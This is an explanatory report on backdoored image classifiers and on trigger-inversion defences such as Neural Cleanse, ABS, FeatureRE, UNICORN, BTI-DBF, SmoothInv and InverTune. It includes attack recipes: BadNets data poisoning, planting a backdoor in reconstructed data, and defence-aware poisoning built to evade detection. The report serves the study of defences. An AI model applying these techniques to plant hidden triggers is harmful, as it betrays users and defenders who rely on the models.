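# Reconstructing model inputs to defend against backdoors, and to attack

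## What is a backdoored model, and what can be rebuilt from it?

A backdoored (or trojaned) model is a machine-learning model that behaves normally unless its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. When the trigger is present, the model produces an output that an attacker chose in advance, called the target. For example, a backdoored image classifier might label street signs correctly in ordinary tests but label any stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign. Usually, someone with influence over the training data or process trained the model to associate the trigger with the target.

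Input reconstruction means searching for inputs that make a trained model produce a chosen output or internal activation. A defender who suspects a backdoor can search for the trigger, or rebuild data resembling the training set and use it to repair the model. An attacker can use the same kind of search to plant a backdoor, and can also design a backdoor so that the defender's search goes wrong.

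### One poisoned classifier

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the standard design in *BadNets* (2017). They started with an ordinary neural network that classified MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 99.5% accuracy. Their simplest trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner. They checked that this corner is always dark in the original images, so that no unmodified image could set off the backdoor. They then copied a random share of the training images, added the bright pixel to the copies, and labelled them with the output they wanted the trigger to produce. Finally, they added the copies to the training set and retrained the network on it.

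*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual explanation for why such a crude recipe works. When a picture of a 7 is labeled "1", only the trigger connects the picture to its label. A bright pixel in a fixed position is also very easy to learn, so the network comes to rely on it.

Two numbers describe how well such an attack has gone. Clean accuracy (CA) is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the target. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write them roughly as

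CA = Pr[ f(x) = y ]  and  ASR = Pr[ f(T(x; τ)) = t ],

where f is the model, x is an image from a held-out test set, y is its true label, T(x; τ) is the same image with trigger τ applied, and t is the target. The attacker wants both to be high, since a user will throw away a model that does badly on ordinary images.

On MNIST, a backdoored network can stay accurate on clean images and still give the attacker's label on triggered ones. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network, and in some cases slightly lower. Error on triggered images, measured against the attacker's labels, was at most 0.09%, which puts the ASR above 99.9%. Testing the network on clean validation images therefore doesn't reveal the backdoor.

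The design also worked on a detector for US traffic signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored detectors classified 90% to 94% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor. The experimenters also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was only one photograph, but it shows that a trigger can be a physical object. In one of these networks, the experimenters found groups of neurons in a late layer that fired only when the trigger was present.

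### How the backdoor gets in, and what the defender holds

Attackers usually plant a backdoor in one of two ways. In the first, the attacker poisons a dataset and the victim trains on it. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a typical version, in which the attacker can alter the published data at will but knows nothing about the victim's network. The defender controls all of training but has no additional samples and does not know whether the data contain poison. Such a defender ends up with the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) and a great deal of data, but no samples they know to be clean.

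In the second route, the attacker supplies a finished model to a victim who outsourced the training or downloaded the model from a public repository. This attacker can do more than the one in the first route. Gu and colleagues assume a malicious trainer can add samples, change the training settings or write the weights by hand, as long as the model has the architecture the user asked for and passes the user's accuracy test. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes an outsourcing case in which the victim has a clean dataset and lacks only computing power. Someone who downloads a model, however, may have the weights but few or no suitable images. In both cases, the defender doesn't know which trigger the attacker used, or whether there is one.

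A backdoor can survive the retraining that downloaded models usually go through before use. Gu and colleagues replaced the last layers of their backdoored US network and retrained only those layers on Swedish signs, leaving the early layers unchanged. The resulting network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones, while a network without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2% after the same process. The backdoor still lowered accuracy on triggered images, but much less than before retraining. Goldblum and colleagues report that retraining the entire network virtually eliminates a basic backdoor of this kind, but this requires clean data, which the defender may not have.

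A defender's position therefore depends on their access to the model and to trustworthy data. A defender with white-box access can read the weights, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. White-box access is strictly better because, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, anyone who holds the full model can also run every query. The worst case is black-box access with no clean samples, which *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) addresses with a method that filters triggers out of inputs as they arrive. Most methods that search for triggers assume the defender has the weights and at least a few clean images.

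### Searching over inputs

Training a network means choosing its weights. The training algorithm holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce a loss L(f(x), y), which measures how far the model's output f(x) is from the desired output y. Input reconstruction swaps the roles. The weights stay fixed and the search adjusts the input:

minimise over x:  L(f(x), y) + R(x).

Here y is the output the searcher wants, and R(x) is an optional penalty on inputs the searcher considers implausible. The procedure starts from a blank or random image and runs it through the network. It then computes the gradient, meaning how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this until the loss stops falling. Backpropagation, the algorithm already used in training, computes the gradient, so anyone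 with the weights has the necessary tools.

The general recipe yields quite different products depending on what the searcher asks for, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

The oldest product is an input that strongly excites a chosen neuron or class. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, called the technique activation maximisation. They looked for the input of a fixed overall brightness (strictly, a fixed norm) that made one unit of a trained network respond most. They expected the answer to depend heavily on the starting point, since the problem has no guarantee of a single best solution. Across nine random starts, however, most runs arrived at roughly the same pattern. These were small networks trained on digits and small patches of natural images, and the result may not extend far beyond them. Simonyan, Vedaldi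 and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to a classifier of 1,000 kinds of object by maximising

S(x) − λ‖x‖²,

where S(x) is the network's raw score for one class and the second term penalises bright images. They used the raw score and not the final probability, because a search can raise a probability merely by lowering the scores of all the other classes. The images they obtained show several aspects of an object at once. They show what the network responds to, and nobody would mistake them for photographs from the training set.

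Reconstructing a sample that does resemble the training data is called model inversion. It began as a privacy attack. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) used a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin to infer a patient's genetic marker from their dose and background. The guesses were up to 58% accurate, compared with 36% without the model. The attack tried every possible value of the marker, which is impractical for an image with thousands of pixels. A year later, *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart) recast the task as the optimisation above and recovered recognisable faces from a face-recognition model, given only a person's name. For the simplest of the three models tested, people who saw the reconstruction identified the right person in a line-up up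 to 87% of the time.

Their experiments also show how much access to the weights speeds up reconstruction. With the weights, reconstruction from the two more complex models took 11 to 21 minutes. With queries alone, the attacker has to estimate the gradient by changing pixels one at a time. For these images of about 10,000 pixels, that meant about 20,000 queries per step and an estimated 50 to 80 days per face. Rounding the model's confidence scores to the nearest 0.1 stopped the query-only attack, at least on the simplest model, where they tried it. These figures are old, and *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks that include some for models that return only a label. The survey also includes prior knowledge in its definition of model inversion. The model alone rarely determines what a plausible face looks like, so whoever runs the search supplies that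 knowledge, for instance by restricting the search to images that a separately trained generator can produce.

Trigger inversion asks for something else again: one pattern that sends many different inputs to the same target. The search is now over the pattern τ, and the loss is a sum over a collection of images x₁, …, xₙ:

minimise over τ:  Σᵢ L(f(T(xᵢ; τ)), t) + λ · size(τ).

The sum matters because small changes can easily fool even an honest model on one image. Images changed in this way are called adversarial examples. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) states the trigger question in logical form: is there a patch that sends every input carrying it to class j? For networks built from ReLU units, a very common type of artificial neuron, the paper proves that this question is complete for a complexity class one level above NP, so it is probably harder than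 the usual hard search problems. This result concerns the worst case. In practice, defenders do not check all inputs and settle for a pattern with a high ASR on the images they have.

Such a pattern may differ from the one the attacker planted. In this report, a "working trigger" is any pattern that activates the backdoor, and the "planted trigger" is the pattern the attacker used in training. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) argues that recovering a working trigger should be studied as its own problem, partly because the strength of the planted trigger poorly predicts how hard it is to find a working one.

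### A five-pixel example

All of this can be worked by hand in a very small model. Consider images of five pixels, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). In clean images the fifth pixel is always 0, like the corner of an MNIST digit. A classifier chooses between two classes, "target" and "other", by computing a margin

m(x) = 2(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄) + 6x₅ − 0.5

and answering "target" when the margin is positive. The first four pixels are the honest part of the task: images that are bright in the first two pixels and dark in the next two belong to the target class. The term 6x₅ is the backdoor.

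On clean images the margin ranges from −4.5, at (0,0,1,1,0), to 3.5, at (1,1,0,0,0). The backdoor term is zero on all of them, so it changes no clean prediction, and measuring clean accuracy does not reveal the backdoor. Setting x₅ = 1 adds 6 to the margin, which raises even the lowest margin to 1.5. The model therefore predicts the target class for every image with the trigger, and the ASR is 100%.

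Suppose a defender who knows nothing about x₅ looks for the fewest pixels they must fix to force each class on every clean image. Fixing one of the first four pixels at the value that favours the chosen class shifts the worst-case margin by 2. The highest clean margin is 3.5, so forcing "other" takes two fixed pixels to bring it below zero. The lowest is −4.5, so forcing "target" without touching x₅ takes three to bring it above zero.

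| Pixels fixed | Margin over all clean images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.5 to 3.5 | Depends on the image |
| x₅ = 1 | 1.5 to 9.5 | Always target |
| x₃ = 1, x₄ = 1 | −4.5 to −0.5 | Always other |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0 | 1.5 to 3.5 | Always target |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | −0.5 to 3.5 | Target on most images |

A clean version of this classifier, without the last pixel's term, would need three pixels to force the target class and two to force the other class. With the backdoor, one pixel is enough to force the target. Neural Cleanse, the first well-known trigger-inversion defence, looks for a class that can be forced by an unusually small change to the input.

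The pattern in the last row of the table, which fixes only x₁ and x₂ at 1, fails when x₃ and x₄ are both very bright. If pixel values are uniformly random, this happens about 3% of the time, so the pattern has an ASR of about 97%. Yet it contains no part of the backdoor, only strong features of the target class itself. A high ASR alone is therefore weak evidence that a pattern comes from a backdoor, and the pattern's size has to be considered too. A working trigger also does not have to match the planted one exactly. The attacker trained with x₅ at 1, but any value above 0.75 forces the target on every image.

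A change that fools a single image looks different from all of these. The image (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0) has a margin of −0.5, and brightening its first pixel by 0.3 makes the model classify it as a target. The same change to (0,0,1,1,0) leaves the margin at −3.9, so the model still doesn't classify that image as a target.

Suppose next that the defender looks for the image with the largest margin instead of a pattern across images. If all five pixels are free, that image is (1,1,0,0,1), with a margin of 9.5. It contains both the trigger and the ordinary features of the class, and nothing in it marks x₅ as suspicious. A penalty on brightness, like the one Simonyan and colleagues used, helps somewhat. With λ = 3, the best image becomes (⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 1), because the penalty dims the pixels with small weights more than the pixel with a large one.

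If the defender instead restricts the search to images that look clean, which here means x₅ = 0, the answer is (1,1,0,0,0), with a margin of 3.5. This is a good example of the target class and contains no trace of the trigger. It suits a defender who wants clean data to repair the model, but not one who wants to know whether the model has a backdoor, because the search has ruled out the trigger in advance. The two aims therefore require opposite choices of the restriction R(x), which is easy to overlook when both are called inversion. Real poisoned models add a complication because their training data included triggered images, so a faithful reconstruction of the target class might or might not show the trigger.

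The margin in this example is linear, so the gradient points the same way everywhere and the search cannot get stuck. In a deep network, the gradient changes from image to image, and a search may stop at a pattern that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

### What an attacker can do with the same search

An attacker who obtains a finished model without its training data cannot poison that data, as in BadNets, but can reconstruct substitute data from the model. Goldblum and colleagues describe a 2018 attack in which the attacker picks neurons that respond to a chosen region of the input, designs a trigger that excites them, adds it to the reconstructed images and retrains a few layers. A defender who lacks clean data also uses reconstruction to replace it, and the attacker and defender may use nearly identical code.

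The attacker can also design the poison around the reconstruction they expect the defender to run, which is called defence-aware poisoning. In the five-pixel model, the defender's clue was that forcing the target took one pixel, while forcing the other class took two. An attacker who expects that comparison could spread the backdoor over three normally dark pixels with a weight of 2 each, instead of one pixel with a weight of 6. Forcing the target on every clean image then takes three pixels and forcing the other class takes two, exactly as in the model without a backdoor, so comparing sizes doesn't reveal the backdoor. However, the trigger is three times as large, and an unconstrained maximisation of the margin would still light all three of its pixels.

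## How does a defender recover a hidden trigger from an image classifier?

A defender who checks a downloaded image classifier for a backdoor doesn't know which class, if any, is the target. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests every class. For each one, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier predict that class, then checks whether one patch is much smaller than the rest. Most later methods keep part of this design and drop one of its assumptions.

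### A mask and a pattern for every class

Neural Cleanse describes a trigger with two arrays of numbers. The pattern Δ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how strongly the pattern replaces the original image there. Putting the trigger on image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ,

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. A pixel with a mask value of 0 stays as it was, and one with a value of 1 takes the pattern's colour. A real sticker would need only 0s and 1s, but gradient descent works in small steps, so the search also allows the values in between.

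For each class t, the defender then solves

minimise over m, Δ:  Σₓ ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|.

The loss ℓ is low when the model assigns the altered image to class t. The term |m| is the sum of the mask values (the L1 norm), which roughly counts the pixels that the patch covers. The weight λ sets how strongly the search favors a smaller patch over a more reliable one. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search to keep the patch working on more than 99% of the clean images.

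As in the five-pixel example, every class has some patch that can force it, even in a clean model, so the defender looks at how large the patch has to be. If the attacker planted a 16-pixel trigger, a patch of that size forces the target class, and a successful search returns one no larger. For any other class, the patch has to outweigh the image's real content, which usually takes many more pixels. This difference in size is an assumption, and it fails if the attacker plants a large trigger.

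### Finding the odd class out

Suppose the search on a ten-class model returns mask sizes of 20, 60, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 and 110. Their median is 82.5. The distances from the median, in the same order, are 62.5, 22.5, 12.5, 7.5, 2.5, 2.5, 7.5, 12.5, 17.5 and 27.5, and the median of these distances is 12.5. Statisticians call this number the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Neural Cleanse uses it to score each class:

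anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. The class at 20 scores 62.5 / (1.4826 × 12.5), or about 3.4. This is above the threshold of 2, and the mask is unusually small rather than large, so the defender concludes that this class is the target of a backdoor. The class at 60 scores only 1.2. With these numbers, only a mask smaller than about 45 would be flagged.

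The test uses medians because they work better when an attacker plants more than one backdoor. With an ordinary mean and standard deviation, the class at 20 would score about 2.3. If a second infected class at 20 replaced the class at 60, it would lower the mean and increase the standard deviation, so both infected classes would score about 1.8 and the test would miss them. With medians, both still score 3.4. Three infected classes would score 2.8 each, but four would score only 1.9 and the test would fail. Wang and colleagues found the same limit in practice on MNIST, which also has ten classes and where they could detect up to three infected ones.

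Their main test used six backdoored models. Four followed the BadNets recipe, with a white square covering about 1% of the image. One of these classified MNIST digits, one classified German traffic signs (the GTSRB dataset), and two recognized faces (YouTube Face and PubFig). The other two models, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, were face-recognition models from the 2018 attack described earlier, in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite chosen neurons. All six scored above 3, while their clean versions all scored below 2.

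The test also wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 people in the YouTube Face model and one class in Trojan Square. If the trigger sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of classes would fall below the threshold by chance, or 29 of 1,283. But the clean YouTube Face model had no false alarms, so chance may not fully explain them. Having so many classes also makes the scan slow: YouTube Face took 5.2 hours, at 14.6 seconds per class. Stopping most searches early and finishing only those for the most suspicious classes, plus a random sample for comparison, cut this to 1.3 hours.

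### What the search brings back

The mask and pattern for the class picked by the outlier test serve as the recovered trigger. The defender can then repair the model by unlearning, which means fine-tuning it to classify images correctly even when the trigger is present. Wang and colleagues took 10% of the clean training data (all of it for PubFig, which is small) and added the recovered trigger to a fifth of those images, keeping the true labels. They fine-tuned the model on this data for one pass, then measured the ASR of the planted trigger, which they had not used in the repair. For comparison, they also fine-tuned on clean images alone.

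| Model | Planted size (pixels) | Recovered size | ASR before repair | ASR after unlearning | ASR after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.0 | 99.9% | 0.6% | 93.4% |
| GTSRB | 16 | 14.7 | 97.4% | 0.1% | 95.7% |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.8 | 97.2% | 6.7% | 95.1% |
| PubFig | 576 | 171.1 | 97.0% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.2 | 99.9% | 3.7% | 10.9% |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

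In the four BadNets models, fine-tuning on clean images alone barely weakened the backdoor, so the repair depended on the recovered trigger. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.6 percentage points, on GTSRB. In the two Trojan models, fine-tuning on clean images alone accounted for most of the repair, so their results are weak evidence about the quality of the recovered triggers.

Those triggers were quite different from the planted ones. In the BadNets models, the search found a patch in the right corner with a few pixels missing or miscoloured. In the Trojan models, it found a patch in another part of the image, six to eleven times smaller than the planted trigger. Both patches worked as triggers, but they activated different neurons. Wang and colleagues compared the 1% of late-layer neurons that each trigger activated most. The sets for the planted and recovered triggers overlapped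 by at least 58% in the BadNets models but only 10% to 12% in the Trojan models (measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set).

This matters for any repair that depends on finding the right neurons. Wang and colleagues also tried pruning, switching off the neurons that responded most to the recovered trigger. On GTSRB, switching off 30% of the neurons in one layer brought the ASR of both the recovered and planted triggers close to zero and lowered clean accuracy by about 5 points. On Trojan Square, the same pruning reduced the recovered trigger's ASR to 10.1% but left the planted trigger's at 87.3%. A defender who tested the repair only with the recovered trigger would have thought it had mostly worked.

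Larger triggers are harder to detect. On GTSRB, the target's mask no longer stood out from the others once the planted square grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The limit was 18% of the image on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face, where forcing the model to choose one face among 1,283 takes a bigger patch even without a backdoor. When several triggers share a target, a single search finds only one of them. Wang and colleagues planted nine in a GTSRB model and needed three rounds of searching and repairing to bring the success rate of all nine below 5%. The standard search also misses a trigger that works only on images from one source class. Finding it requires searching every pair of source and target classes, which multiplies the computation by the number of classes.

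### Antlers, wings and adversarial noise

A search for any pattern that forces a class may find one unrelated to a backdoor. The pattern might be an adversarial perturbation, which exploits a weakness also found in clean models, or a natural feature of the class, like the pattern in the five-pixel example that forced the target 97% of the time without using the backdoor. Neural Cleanse guards against this only by comparing pattern sizes across classes. That comparison fails if an uninfected class has a very compact feature, or if the search on the infected class finds a natural feature instead of the trigger.

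*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) showed that Neural Cleanse can return either the planted trigger or a natural feature of the target class. The paper tested a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a yellow rectangle planted as the trigger for "airplane". Depending on its random starting point, Neural Cleanse recovered something close to the rectangle 60% of the time and a shape like a wing the other 40%. For "deer", which had no backdoor, it returned a shape like an antler. On this type of model, it detected every trigger covering up to 4% of the image, 40% of those covering 6%, and none that were larger. This limit is much lower than in the original tests, perhaps because photographs of animals and vehicles contain compact features that are already enough to make the model choose a class.

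ABS (artificial brain stimulation) starts inside the network instead of relying on images alone to guide the search. The defender runs one clean image through the model and picks a neuron. They then raise and lower its activation, holding the other neurons in that layer fixed, and watch the output for each class. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, the neuron has an activation of 20 on a normal image. Raising it to 70 increases the output for one class from 0.1 to 1.2 and changes the prediction. Calculating this response exactly would take time exponential in the number of layers, so ABS samples it at selected points.

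A neuron is suspicious if it raises the output for the same class on every image. ABS therefore scores each neuron by the smallest increase it produces across the available images, minus the increase it produces for the runner-up class. The subtraction filters out neurons that respond to features shared by several classes. One image per class is enough for this step because a trigger is supposed to work on any image.

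The ten most suspicious neurons then go through a trigger search. For each one, ABS minimises

w₁ · (change in the other neurons) − w₂ · (activation of the suspect) + w₃ · size(m) − w₄ · similarity(x, x′),

with an extra penalty if the mask exceeds a set size. The first term is how ABS tries to exclude natural features. A wing or an antler excites many neurons together, so an input that drives up one of them disturbs the others as well. A neuron that training has devoted to the trigger should be easier to excite alone. If the resulting pattern sends the remaining clean images to the target, ABS counts the model as backdoored.

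Liu and colleagues ran ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 honest models. The patterns it recovered from backdoored models had an ASR of at least 90% for every combination of model and trigger except a traffic-sign detector with a bomb-shaped trigger, where the ASR was 77%. In most groups of honest models the highest ASR was far lower, but in two of the CIFAR-10 groups it reached 80%, again with patterns that resembled antlers. In one of these two groups, only 2 of the 20 honest models reached 80%, and most stayed below 65%. ABS therefore reduced the problem of natural features but didn't remove it. Its other weakness is that it assumes one neuron can carry the backdoor. If an attacker spread the backdoor over a group of neurons, ABS would have to test combinations of neurons, and there are far too many to try. *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, a Purdue University dissertation,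 adds a method that compares features directly to tell complex injected triggers from natural ones.

### Triggers that are not patches

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is the same set of pixels in every image. An attacker can instead use an Instagram-style colour filter, a slight warp of the image (WaNet), or a different pattern for each image (the input-aware attack). These triggers may alter almost every pixel, so a small mask can't describe them. ABS also searches over basic transformations of the image, so it can handle simple filters, but not much beyond them.

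Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), looked for what such triggers have in common after the network has processed them. Their method, FeatureRE, cuts the model in two at its last convolutional layer. The front part A turns an image into a list of internal features, and the back part B turns the features into a prediction. In several backdoored models, the experimenters found that triggered images all had nearly the same values in a small group of features, whatever else the image contained. Geometrically, such images lie on a hyperplane, a flat surface on which some coordinates are fixed and the rest are free. FeatureRE searches for this surface and for an image transformation F that leads to it:

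minimise over F, m:  ℓ(y, B((1 − m) ⊙ a + m ⊙ t)),

subject to  ‖F(x) − x‖ ≤ τ₁,  std(m ⊙ A(F(x))) ≤ τ₂,  ‖m‖ ≤ τ₃.

Here y is the suspected class, a is the feature list of a clean image, m is now a mask over features, and t is the average feature list of the transformed images. The transformation F is a small neural network. The search has to include F because a defender who edited the features directly could choose values that no real image produces.

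The limits serve the same purpose as mask size in Neural Cleanse. The transformed image must stay close to the original, and the mask may cover only about 5% of the features. The middle condition requires the selected features to have almost the same values across all transformed images. This addresses the objection about adversarial perturbations, because an ordinary perturbation can push different images over the boundary in different ways. FeatureRE then flags a model if the recovered trigger's attack success rate exceeds 80%, without comparing classes.

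With ten clean images per class, FeatureRE correctly classified an average of 93% of models as backdoored or clean. Its advantage came from detecting triggers that are not patches. Among 20 CIFAR-10 models with input-aware triggers, it detected 19 and ABS detected 3. It wrongly flagged 1 of the 20 clean models in the same test, and ABS flagged none. To repair backdoored models, Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the features in the mask, which lowered the average attack success rate from 96.76% to 0.26%. I-BAU, an unlearning method, lowered it to 7.29% on the same models. However, when they trained models specifically to mix trigger features with ordinary ones, FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell to 65%. This training also lowered the models' accuracy on clean images by about 7 points.

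The same group at Rutgers University later put the different kinds of trigger into one formula. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, describe a triggered image as

x̃ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ t),

where φ converts the image into some other representation and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image alone, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. With other choices of φ, a small mask can describe a colour filter, a warp or a reduction in colour depth. UNICORN doesn't know which representation the attacker used, so it trains one neural network to act as φ and another to act as its inverse. It does this while searching for the mask and pattern, and minimises the loss ℓ(y, f(x̃)) under four conditions: converting an image there and back must nearly reproduce it, the mask must cover less than 10% of the new representation, the triggered image must look like the original, and the trigger's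 features must override the others.

To check the last condition, UNICORN combines the suspicious features of a triggered image with all the remaining features of a different clean image, and requires the model to still predict the target. A pattern that works only with the content of a particular image fails this test. In an experiment with eight attacks on one architecture, the recovered triggers had an average attack success rate of 94.25% with this condition and 64.56% without it.

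Across eight attacks and nine architectures, UNICORN's triggers had an average attack success rate of 95.60% on images that the search had not used. Wang and colleagues also compared UNICORN with Neural Cleanse on one CIFAR-10 architecture. For an ordinary patch, UNICORN reached 99.61% and Neural Cleanse 92.40%. The gap was wider for the warping attack, at 99.95% and 61.90%. These figures show that UNICORN finds patterns that work, but not that the patterns use the planted backdoor, especially since two neural networks give the search a lot of freedom.

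### Separating the benign features first

The methods so far all begin by guessing what a backdoor looks like, whether a small patch, a devoted neuron or a fixed group of features. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, turned the order around. A defender has no triggered images but does have clean ones, so their method, BTI-DBF, first learns which features the model needs for its honest work. It splits the network into a front part Sₐ and a back part S_b and looks for a feature mask m:

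minimise over m:  Σ [ ℓ(S_b(Sₐ(x) ⊙ m), y) − ℓ(S_b(Sₐ(x) ⊙ (1 − m)), y) ],

where y is now the true label of x. The features that m selects should be enough to classify clean images correctly, and the features that it leaves out should give wrong answers. The method treats those leftover features as the place where a backdoor would be.

It then trains a generator G, a network that takes a clean image and returns an altered one:

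minimise over G:  Σ ( ‖(Sₐ(x) − Sₐ(G(x))) ⊙ m‖ − ‖(Sₐ(x) − Sₐ(G(x))) ⊙ (1 − m)‖ ),

with a limit on how far G(x) may differ from x. The altered image should keep its benign features and change the leftover ones as much as possible. This is how BTI-DBF tries to exclude natural features, since adding a wing to a picture of a dog would change the features that the model uses to recognise airplanes. The formula also contains no target class. The defender finds the target afterwards by running the altered images through the model and seeing which class comes up most. Without a search for every class, the process took 60 seconds on CIFAR-10, more than 20 times faster than UNICORN.

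Xu and colleagues used the target class to check whether each method had found the backdoor at all. For each attack, they trained ten backdoored CIFAR-10 models with different targets and ran each method five times per model. The table gives the share of these 50 runs in which the recovered triggers identified the correct class. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
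|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended pattern | 100% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| Label-consistent | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| WaNet (warping) | 16% | 18% | 86% | 100% |
| Input-aware | 18% | 22% | 18% | 100% |
| BppAttack (colour depth) | 16% | 16% | 34% | 98% |

FeatureRE's low scores on WaNet and input-aware triggers are hard to reconcile with its own paper's tests, where it detected 18 and 19 of 20 such models. The two measurements differ, since flagging a model as backdoored is easier than identifying its target, and Xu and colleagues were running a competitor's method. Their test also included only backdoored models, so it doesn't measure how often BTI-DBF would wrongly flag a clean model. False alarms are a concern because the method's first step always leaves some features over, whether or not there is a backdoor. Still, separating the features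 helped. Without that step, BTI-DBF identified the right target in only 22% to 68% of runs, depending on the attack.

To repair the model, BTI-DBF fine-tunes it on the generated images with their true labels. One round often left the attack success rate (ASR) too high, at 21.54% for BadNets and 42.31% for BppAttack. Alternating between repairing the model and retraining the generator reduced these rates to 1.36% and 5.02%. Across three datasets, the repaired models all had an ASR below 10% and lost less than 5 percentage points of accuracy on clean images.

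### Starting from a single image

Neural Cleanse needs many images because the requirement to fool all of them at once is what rules out ordinary adversarial perturbations. With one image, almost any small disturbance in the right direction will do. Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, replaced the missing images with random noise. Their method, SmoothInv, makes N noisy copies of the image and averages the model's predictions:

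G(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ F(x + δᵢ),

where F gives the model's class probabilities and each δᵢ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise. It then looks for a change p to the image that makes this averaged model choose class t:

minimise over p:  −log G(x + p)ₜ,  subject to ‖p‖₂ ≤ ε.

Noise tends to disrupt fragile adversarial perturbations, but the planted triggers in these experiments mostly survived it. The gradient of the averaged model therefore points towards features that withstand noise, including the trigger. SmoothInv uses no mask or size penalty and only limits the total change to ε.

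Sun and Kolter tested SmoothInv on four backdoored models, including one from TrojAI, a public benchmark of clean and backdoored models. Given one image and the target, Neural Cleanse produced triggers with an ASR between 0% and 16%. SmoothInv's search without the noise reached 36% to 85%, and with the noise it reached 88% to nearly 100%. In two models, the attacker had placed a tiny trigger in the top left corner, and SmoothInv's changes also appeared there. These results are somewhat favourable to SmoothInv because Sun and Kolter reported the best of several settings for each image.

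When the target class is unknown, SmoothInv identifies it by adding the change it found for each class to other clean images. Comparing mask sizes wouldn't work, because every class gets the same limit ε. All four models misclassified the other images when given the change for the true target, but rarely when given the change for an ordinary class. The search needs only one image, but identifying the target takes a few more. SmoothInv works only for patches, and Sun and Kolter think that warps and filters would need a different way of limiting the change.

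### Models that match images with text

Searching class by class requires a fixed list of classes, which OpenAI's CLIP doesn't have. CLIP converts images and captions into points in a shared space, and a user classifies an image by finding the nearest of the captions they supply. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended trigger inversion to such models, using adversarial perturbations as a clue to the target.

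InverTune first builds one perturbation that causes errors on as many images as possible, without aiming at any class. It then picks the label whose frequency rises most:

target = the label y with the largest P_adv(y) − P_clean(y),

where the two terms are the shares of perturbed and clean images that the model assigns to y. In a model with the target "mushroom", that label's share rose by 97.23 percentage points. The next largest rise was 2.13 points, for "agaric", a kind of mushroom. The defender still has to supply a set of labels to count, so this step can't name a target that is missing from it.

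With the target in hand, InverTune searches for a mask and pattern as Neural Cleanse does, but with four terms in the loss:

λ₁ · L_align + λ₂ · L_emb + λ₃ · L_sim + λ₄ · |m|.

The first term draws the triggered image towards the target's caption and away from other captions. The second keeps the triggered image close to the original in the shared space, the third keeps the two images visually similar, and the last keeps the mask small. The defender then finds the neurons that respond most to the recovered trigger and fine-tunes only those, so that they behave the same with and without the trigger. Sun and colleagues used 50,000 clean images in all, though the fine-tuning needed only 64.

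InverTune's hardest test was BadCLIP, an attack designed for CLIP. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, InverTune lowered the attack success rate from 98.36% to 0.49%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 58.32% to 55.25%. With the best competing defence, the attack still succeeded 17.78% of the time.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the trigger search was necessary, since the adversarial perturbation had already pointed to the target. When they repaired models with six different backdoors using the perturbation instead of the recovered trigger, the average attack success rate afterwards was 53.21%, compared with 0.13% using the recovered trigger. The perturbed images also lay far from the triggered ones in the model's feature space.

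## Can inputs rebuilt from a model replace the clean data needed to repair it?

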